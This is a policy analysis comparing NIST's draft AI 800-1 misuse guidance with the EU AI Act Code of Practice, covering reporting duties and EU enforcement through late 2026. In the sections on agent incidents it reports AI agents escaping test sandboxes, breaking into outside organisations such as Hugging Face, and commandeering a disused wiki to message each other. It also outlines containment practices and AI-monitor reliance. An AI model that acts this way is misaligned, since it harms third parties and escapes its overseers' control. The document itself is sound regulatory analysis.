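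The second reading is better, but it becomes less reassuring as models improve. The Code in effect bars signatories from publishing any model whose risks are acceptable only because of safeguards that users can remove. This may not be much of an obstacle for a model trained with just over 10^25 operations in 2026, because such a model is no longer at the frontier. But it could rule out publishing an open model that matches the best closed ones, unless developers find safeguards that users can't remove. Since each company sets its own risk tiers, the developer that wants to publish is the first to decide when a model has reached that point. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025 according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025), avoids the Code's specific test but still has a duty under Article 55 to mitigate systemic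 risks.

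## What happened to the US guidance after January 2025?

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST published the second draft, and revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. That order had led to the guidance, but NIST can publish voluntary advice without a president's instruction, and at first it continued the work. On 4 February, NIST updated its notice of the second draft and kept comments open until 15 March.

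Commenters expected NIST to publish a final version. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), published on 19 March, welcomed the fuller advice for cloud providers and other companies in the supply chain. It proposed five changes to strengthen "the final document". The first concerned risk thresholds, on which the second draft was less firm than the first draft.

### A draft that stayed a draft

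No final version of AI 800-1 followed the second draft. In early December 2026, NIST's list of news from the centre responsible for the guidance had one entry on AI 800-1, the January 2025 announcement of that draft, and no final text or notice of withdrawal. An older page, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), still invited comments by 15 March 2025, a year after that deadline had passed.

NIST continued to use the draft. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, reported that NIST planned a series of "overlays", sets of security controls adapted to particular uses of AI, drawing on "Draft NIST AI 800-1" and its established security standards. Developers can still download and follow the draft. But NIST has not updated its advice on misuse since January 2025, although it had called the methods immature.

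NIST did not explain the delay in its notices. The most likely reason is a change in what the government wanted from the AI Safety Institute, which wrote the guidance. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. In NIST documents from October 2026, "SI" therefore covers ordinary AI models too.

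NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current mandate. CAISSI is industry's main government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses AI systems from rival countries, including for hidden backdoors.

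Those examples match the subjects of the second draft's two longest appendices, so the topic alone can't explain why NIST stopped. The mandate includes developing guidelines and best practices to measure and improve the security of AI systems, but not advising companies on how to weigh the danger their customers pose.

CAISI, the institute's successor, is to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The mandate does not name the AI Act, but the Act is an obvious target because it binds American developers that sell in the EU. The institute's own 2024 draft asked companies for many of the same things that the Code now requires.

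### New documents on measurement

In July 2025, Trump used the White House's AI Action Plan to give CAISI the further task of collaborating with leading American developers. The plan also prompted NIST's work on AI incidents. NIST then published three more documents in the AI 800 series, all about how to measure or observe AI systems.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft of AI 800-2, which covers tests that a computer can run and mark without human help. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. It said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. Stanford HAI had asked for guidance like this in 2024.

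AI 800-3 covers the statistics. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and the two need different calculations. In an invented example, a model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions about hazardous chemistry, so its accuracy on that set is 60%. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger field, its accuracy across the field could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 70%. NIST recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that can estimate both the difficulty of each question and the AI model's ability.

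The difference also matters for the Code. If a company started its next risk tier at 65%, this model would be safely below that threshold on the first measure, but the company could not be sure of that on the second.

For AI 800-4, NIST gathered findings from workshops and published research on the practices and challenges of monitoring AI systems after deployment. NIST has since started a new series for its AI work, SP 2400. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, presents a draft in that series, SP 2400-801, with comments due by 22 February 2027.

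SP 2400-801 is the closest thing to a continuation of AI 800-1, though measuring uplift was only one step in the process AI 800-1 set out. Given the new number, the unpublished final version of AI 800-1 could in principle appear under another title, but NIST has listed no such document.

### More government testing

The government's own testing grew in the same period. Before the change of administration, the American and British institutes had jointly tested models ahead of release. CAISI continued to work with its British counterpart and evaluated Chinese models. NIST lists evaluations of several DeepSeek models, then of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which the company released with open weights in June. NIST later added an entry on its successor, GLM-5.3.

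A government can easily test open-weight models because anyone can download them. Testing an American company's closed model before release depends on the company's cooperation, so the centre's mandate relies on voluntary agreements. Public assessments of open models can also help developers elsewhere estimate marginal risk by showing what attackers can already get.

CAISI also signed agreements with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal bodies buy AI, and with the non-profit OpenMined. Its partnership with the data company Scale AI led to DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported in October that DualChem was the partnership's first benchmark. The government can use these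 tests to learn what a model can do, but they don't give the developer a procedure for deciding how to respond.

### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". He ordered a clearinghouse for security problems found with AI, wider access to AI defence tools for state and local authorities, and a voluntary framework, due by 1 August, for developers to engage with the government before releasing a model. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) described the order as "light-touch" and about cyber risk. Mondaq called it a notable departure for an administration that had consistently resisted measures it thought might slow AI.

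The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that, under the framework, the government could get access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before their wider release. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models cross the threshold for coverage. NIST's director is among the officials the agencies consult.

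NIST wrote the 2024 and 2025 drafts, so this reduced its role. A company knows before training whether it will pass the EU's compute threshold, but it can't calculate whether it will cross the new classified US threshold, and may learn the answer only when the model is nearly ready. The US system has the advantage of measuring a dangerous ability directly.

The agencies finished the framework for voluntary tests of AI models' offensive hacking abilities on time. A White House official said that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration declined to publish the framework (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*), so outsiders can't check what the tests involve or what happens to a model that does alarmingly well on them.

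Secrecy may be sensible for the test questions, but it's harder to justify for the procedure. The NIST drafts gave any developer a method it could apply to weapons, hacking and abusive images, while the framework gives the government early access to a few companies' models, for one kind of misuse.

### Is it licensing under another name?

Two events in June shaped how people read the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). One of the models was Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban on foreigners using it "chaotic" and suggested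 that the episode might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, attributed this to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said the arrangement was the best way to work towards wider access, but that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

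Some critics took these cases as proof that the framework was not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was published on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that a supposedly voluntary programme would work as compulsory pre-approval, and now wrote that events had proved this correct. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, likewise called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

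Others objected to how the government used its power. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called the actual system the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the fact. The commentator suspected that the administration was less frightened by the model than hostile to Anthropic, with which it had fought over military uses of Claude. RANE worried more that limits on releases and exports would slow American companies and help Chinese ones.

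The administration says it has not created a licensing system. The White House opposes regulating AI, the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, and officials describe the tests as voluntary. Just Security, an online legal forum, explained that the president could not lawfully have gone further without relying on an existing statute, which he did not do, or getting Congress to pass a new one. Courts would quickly block a permit system without such a basis.

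The administration is right that this is not legally a licensing system, since no developer needs a licence and a real system would have published criteria and a way to appeal. But that doesn't help a company that receives an export order, because export controls have their own statutes. A developer that declines a voluntary test has to consider that the same government can restrict its model by other means. "Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of what Anthropic and OpenAI went through in June, though two cases are weak evidence of a settled system. Axios' *AI+ Government* more cautiously called it a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

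In these cases the American government intervened more directly than the AI Act requires European officials to before a release. Under the Code, the signatory decides whether to release a model. The European system is more binding but also more predictable, since a company can read the Code's requirements in advance.

### Guidance on agents that nobody told to attack

The June order dealt with people who use AI to hack. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others reported that their own models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA responded with guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in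 which companies test models.

The guidance consists of ten voluntary practices on preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. It is meant for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, noted that it applies especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

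The central term is "SI control incident", which occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep people in control. Actions are uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed them. Incidents need not involve hacking, and include an agent making unauthorised payments or moving machinery without permission. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without causing one.

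Among the more specific recommendations, the three agencies advise companies to:

- give an agent only the access it needs, on computer systems used once and then discarded;
- restrict the channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored;
- assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws;
- build ways to stop an agent quickly, and practise using them;
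- work with independent outside auditors;
- notify the government and affected parties, and share information publicly.

The last recommendation is also voluntary, whereas the Code makes reporting serious incidents a commitment. CyberScoop also reported that the agencies want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and caution against relying only on other AI systems to restrain a model. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, had told Congress earlier that month that relying almost entirely on AI monitors had become normal practice among leading companies because there was too much data for people to check.

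This guidance covers almost exactly what the second draft left out, such as an agent that breaks into a stranger's server unprompted. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads, the resulting actions count as instructed under a footnote in the October guidance, so the break-in would not primarily be a control incident. The most relevant text for that case is SP 2400-102, a draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released on 9 November, which focuses on attacks against agent systems and ways to limit the damage.

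The October practices bring US guidance closer to the Code's loss-of-control category. But they mostly cover containing an agent and cleaning up afterwards, and a company could follow all ten without deciding whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release.

Misuse reappears in the incident work only as one of several causes of harm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The meeting covered attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources for model developers.

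### Which parts of the second draft have successors?

Set against the second draft's seven objectives, the later documents cluster around measurement and incidents.

| Objective in AI 800-1 | Closest later document from NIST | Subject of the later document |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | None listed | – |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | None listed | – |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | October 2026 practices | Stopping agents from copying weights or reaching outside systems |
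| 4. Measure misuse risk | AI 800-2, AI 800-3, draft SP 2400-801 | Benchmarks, statistics, uplift |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | October 2026 practices, draft SP 2400-102 | Containing agents, limiting attacks on AI systems |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | AI 800-4, October 2026 practices | Following deployed systems, handling incidents |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | October 2026 practices | Reporting incidents |

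Under the first two objectives, a developer works out who might misuse its model, how much harm it will tolerate and what it will do if the risk is too high. Progress on measurement doesn't replace that work. A company may now get better federal advice on running an uplift study than it could in January 2025, but for advice on responding to a bad result it still has to rely on the old draft or the Code.

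### The White House Accord

The administration has also begun to ask companies how they organise safety internally, through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. In early December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

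These commitments could allow closer scrutiny of a company than either the hacking tests or the October practices, because an auditor can examine how it makes decisions. Their effect on misuse depends on the standards, which could fill the gap that AI 800-1 left if they cover threat assessment and release decisions, but not if they deal mainly with containing agents. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due.

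## What must developers report, and has the EU enforced its rules?

NIST suggests that developers publish reports on how they manage misuse and that they warn one another about incidents. Signatories to the Code must report to the AI Office, in some cases within two days. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. By early December it had demanded information from leading developers but had not opened a formal case.

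### Public reports and confidential reports

NIST's seventh objective, disclosure, mainly serves the public and other companies. In the second draft, NIST suggests that developers publish a transparency report regularly, for example with each major model version. The report would cover evaluation methods and results, the safeguards on each distribution channel, training data relevant to misuse, and how the company decides on releases. Developers can leave out details that would endanger the public or weaken a safeguard. NIST also suggests sharing threat profiles with other companies, so that they don't each have to work out the same threats alone.

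The Code's main report is confidential. Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. Besides the company's reasons for accepting the risk, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the report to include:

- all evaluation results needed to understand the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
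- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- the safeguards the company uses and their limitations;
- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows;
- the principles the company wants the model to follow, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model);
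- plans for developing the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so.

The samples must be random so that companies cannot pick flattering ones, and the AI Office can ask for more. Signatories must also report developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as a new way of improving models, or model reasoning that is harder for people to read. This gives the AI Office some warning of where the technology is heading.

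A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay that explains why it accepted the risks and describes any changes to the risk landscape. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results. Even an on-time report may arrive on the day of release, so the AI Office may not have time to object beforehand.

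Signatories must update the report when something seriously weakens their case for accepting the risk, such as better testing methods, new tools for the model, or a serious incident or near miss involving that model or a similar one. If they deliberately change a model in a way that requires an update, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed, will be replaced by a stronger one within a month, or counts as "similarly safe or safer". Signatories must review their Framework at least once a year and record any failures to follow it.

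The public may see much less, because signatories must publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company that followed NIST's optional advice could tell the public more than the Code requires.

| Subject | NIST second draft (all advice) | The Code (required of signatories) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | The public and other companies | The AI Office |
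| When to report on a model | Regularly, for example with each major version | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Public version | A transparency report | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Incidents | Share verified reports of misuse | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Responsibility | Clear roles for responding to incidents | Clear roles for all systemic risk, up to the board |
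| Keeping records | Suggested documentation, with no set period | 10 years for model documentation, 5 for incident records |

Confidential reports let a regulator read trade secrets and dangerous test details that no company should publish. But researchers and journalists can't check whether the regulator is reading the reports carefully. The Code would be better if it also required a public summary for every new systemic-risk model, with the sensitive parts removed.

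### Who is responsible inside the company?

NIST recommends an organisational plan for managing misuse and clear responsibilities for responding to incidents, but does not give the board a role. The Code's eighth commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. They can satisfy it with the following arrangement, as long as it suits the risks of their models:

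- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks those activities create.
- A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not run research or product development.
- An internal auditor, or someone in a similar role, checks the whole system and reports to the board.

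Under this arrangement, executives who want a launch to go ahead are not the only ones judging its risks. This reduces the conflict of interest but cannot remove it, because most of the people judging the risks still work for the company. Smaller companies can have one board member do the committee's job.

The board must also check that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code lists signs of one, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, or the company not punishing employees who take evidence of systemic risk to the authorities. These signs are only examples, but EU whistleblower law applies separately. The AI Office has set up a secure channel for people working with AI providers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission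 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Protection for outside researchers

The Code protects outside evaluators who get free access to a released model only if they follow the company's disclosure procedure and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators.

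NIST's suggested promise not to sue covers more people than the Code's because it protects any outside safety researcher who acts in good faith and follows the developer's disclosure policy. NIST also suggests bug bounties, which pay researchers who find flaws. The Code lists bug bounties only as one example of how to monitor a model. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw but was not selected as an evaluator would therefore be better off with a company that followed NIST's advice, although a signatory to the Code is free to offer the same protection.

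### Deadlines for reporting incidents

NIST leaves developers to define which misuse events they will report. They would share verified reports with others, such as incident databases and other developers. NIST sets no deadline, and its examples of recipients do not include a regulator.

Signatories to the Code must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm:

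| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

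Companies have longer to report a death than a hack. This is probably because a hack can spread while the authorities wait for a report, whereas it may take time to establish that a model contributed to a death.

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. An analysis of the underlying cause can follow. The Code's signatories recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to do so.

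Suppose a company learns on 1 March that one of its agents has broken into a hospital supplier's servers. Its first report is due by 6 March. If it files that day and the incident remains unresolved, it must send updates at least every four weeks, so the first three updates are due by 3 April, 1 May and 29 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 June, the final report is due by 9 August. If the attack had also shut down a power grid, the first report would have been due by 3 March.

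These deadlines give a company that monitors its agents poorly more time to report an incident, because it will learn about the incident late. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to search for incidents in sources such as media and police reports, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report them.

### What powers does the Commission have?

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission got its full enforcement powers only a year later. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely in the meantime on alerts from an independent panel of scientists.

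The Commission gained its full enforcement powers on schedule on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall models on the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The maximum fine is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

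European lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law known as the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover sensitive uses such as hiring, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Commission listed no change to the duties of general-purpose model providers or to the start of enforcement.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content, effective 2 December 2026. The ban partly fills the Code's gap on such images, although it applies to finished AI systems, while the Code applies to the models inside them.

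The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a separate regulation that entered into force on 10 August, sets out how the Commission uses its powers. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, where this is needed to keep the evaluation confidential.

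The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. In judging their independence, it considers whether they have had a contract with the company or another AI provider in the previous 12 months. This should prevent obvious conflicts of interest, but it may also rule out some of the most experienced testers, because the Code requires companies to hire outside evaluators and there are few of them.

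### AI agents got out of their tests

The first test of these rules came from incidents that had already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a restricted environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The German broadcaster DW reported that the agent had been trying to reach the goal of its test. Nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently.

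Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). According to Google, the model did so because it believed the credentials it guessed were within the scope of the test.

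NIST's reporting advice covers only misuse, so it would not apply to any of these incidents, and the joint US practices of October 2026 are voluntary. The Code requires signatories to report serious breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs. But the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not reported a May incident in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code. If that incident counted as a serious breach, OpenAI missed the reporting deadline by months.

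In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to message each other. OpenAI filed a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not say when. A Commission spokesperson said incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. Without the filing date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. The Commission could publish the dates of such reports without revealing anything sensitive.

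### What has the Commission done so far?

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, the day before its new powers took effect, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Later that month it used those powers for the first time, sending developers formal requests for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, declined to name the developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

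In October, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), testing by outsiders, and monitoring of how people use the models. The Code has requirements on each, so signatories should already have had most of the answers on file.

On 9 October the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting about models escaping control. The European Commission lists Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, as panel members. Because the panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, these three can now help identify possible breaches of the rules they helped write.

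On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether any victims were based in the EU.

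In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The requests are an early form of enforcement. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so the lack of a formal case doesn't mean it has been inactive. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, said the requests were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

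### Does the Act cover tests on unreleased models?

Any case against the two companies will have to address Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the German think tank cep, argues that the exemption covers the Hugging Face breach because the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. It adds that the Article 55 duty to report incidents applies only to providers of models already on the market.

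The structure of the Act supports this reading. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market. The Commission's power to withdraw or recall a model makes little sense if nobody outside the company can use it.

The Commission says that providers must assess and reduce an advanced model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Similarly, the Code's signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and they promise to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable.

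The two positions are easier to reconcile for a model that a company later sells. Article 55 applies once the company puts the model on the market, and in the Commission's view the company must by then have managed the model's risks from the start of training. For a model that never leaves the company, the exemption is harder to reconcile with the Commission's view. The Code cannot settle the matter because it cannot extend the Act. A signatory could argue that it accepted the wider duty voluntarily, and that the Commission can fine it only for breaching the Act.

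The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an agent that escapes from a closed test does not fit it well.

The facts of the OpenAI case may matter more than the general question. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already released and available in Europe, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. That would make it hard for OpenAI to claim an exemption for work "before" release, although it could argue that a test of an unreleased model happened to involve a released one.

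The Commission could also avoid the exemption by focusing on released models. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is a reason for a signatory to update the Model Report of a model it already sells and to review its Framework. If an unreleased model escapes from a test, the company must therefore consider whether its released models might do the same. A company that didn't would break its commitments on a product that the Act plainly covers. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but the Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on the released models.

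The companies also have a defence based on timing. The OpenAI incidents took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine, and a court might reject a penalty that was not available at the time. But the duties had already applied for a year, and the Commission could focus on what the companies did after that date, such as failing to report an earlier incident or to correct a weak Framework.

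Critics of the exemption have the better policy argument. Lawmakers had good reason to spare laboratories from product rules while their work stayed internal. That reason no longer applies once a test harms an outside organisation, which suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. The Commission can defend its wider reading of the Act, but lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating that the exemption ends when a model accesses systems its developer has no permission to use.

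### What could a formal case achieve?

If the Commission opens proceedings and reaches preliminary findings against a company, the company has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask to see the evidence. The Commission can then impose a fine, generally within five years of the conduct, or close the case. It can reopen a closed case if the company gave misleading information or broke a binding promise.

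The Commission can also order temporary measures before opening proceedings where there is an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest. For example, it can keep a model off the market after a preliminary finding that the company broke the Act. This limits the value of the research exemption to a company that hopes to sell its model, because even if the Commission can't punish what happened in a test, it can treat the result as evidence when the company tries to release the model.

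Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools but sees an obvious loophole, since a company can say that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He wants regulators to check whether signatories are keeping their Code commitments and to clarify which remedies they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company fixes the safety problem. Cutting off access would address the cause more directly than a fine, because the danger came from tests in which models could reach outside systems.

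Enforcement depends largely on whether the AI Office has enough staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported, before the new powers took effect, that 40 people there worked on AI safety. They have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and evaluate models made by some of the world's richest companies. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers are sufficient but has called on the Commission to give the office the political backing, money and expertise to use them.

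## Which approach did developers adopt in practice?

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document to show that they comply with new laws on advanced AI. Those companies' publications show very little sign of the NIST drafts. But a company can sign the Code without changing anything, and the largest developers had safety policies before the Code existed. Signatures, written policies and conduct at a model's release therefore need separate checks.

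### Who signed

By 1 August 2025, the day before the AI Act's duties for model providers took effect, 26 companies had signed the EU Code of Practice, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). One early version of the public list had 28 names, plus Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. By September 2026 the European Commission listed xAI and 21 other companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

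Eight names were no longer on the list: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta had been added. The Commission did not explain the changes alongside the list. The eight may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or the Commission may have decided that they didn't qualify, since the Code is open only to companies that provide general-purpose models or may do so in future. None of the eight is a major developer, and every large company on the earlier list was still there.

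The safety chapter affects fewer companies than even the shorter list suggests. That list includes the business software company ServiceNow and the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, but the experts who drafted the chapter expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties. The European Commission says a company without a systemic-risk model may still sign the chapter, and should then specify which of its models it will apply the measures to. The signatories most likely to have systemic-risk models are the six large developers named above and xAI.

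Companies had practical reasons to sign even if they disliked the text. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Google signed, but Kent Walker, head of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, wrote that the Act and the Code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. A signature therefore shows that a company prefers a known route to compliance, but it is weak evidence that the company agrees with the rules.

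### Who stayed out

Meta announced before the first list of signatories appeared that it would not sign the Code. According to Euronews, it argued that the Code would hold back innovation and that European AI policy was on the wrong course. PPC Land reported that Meta also cited legal uncertainties. Meta was still missing from the list in September 2026, although the European Commission lists it as a signatory of a separate 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content.

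Meta's refusal matters more since October 2026, when it released Muse Wonder, a model it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights. Constantin (2026) argued in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's duties under the AI Act depend on this decision, but the decision affects only some documentation duties, and only for a model without systemic risk. If Meta's claim about its performance is right, Muse Wonder is almost certainly a systemic-risk model, and Meta would owe all four Article 55 duties in Europe whether or not it published the weights.

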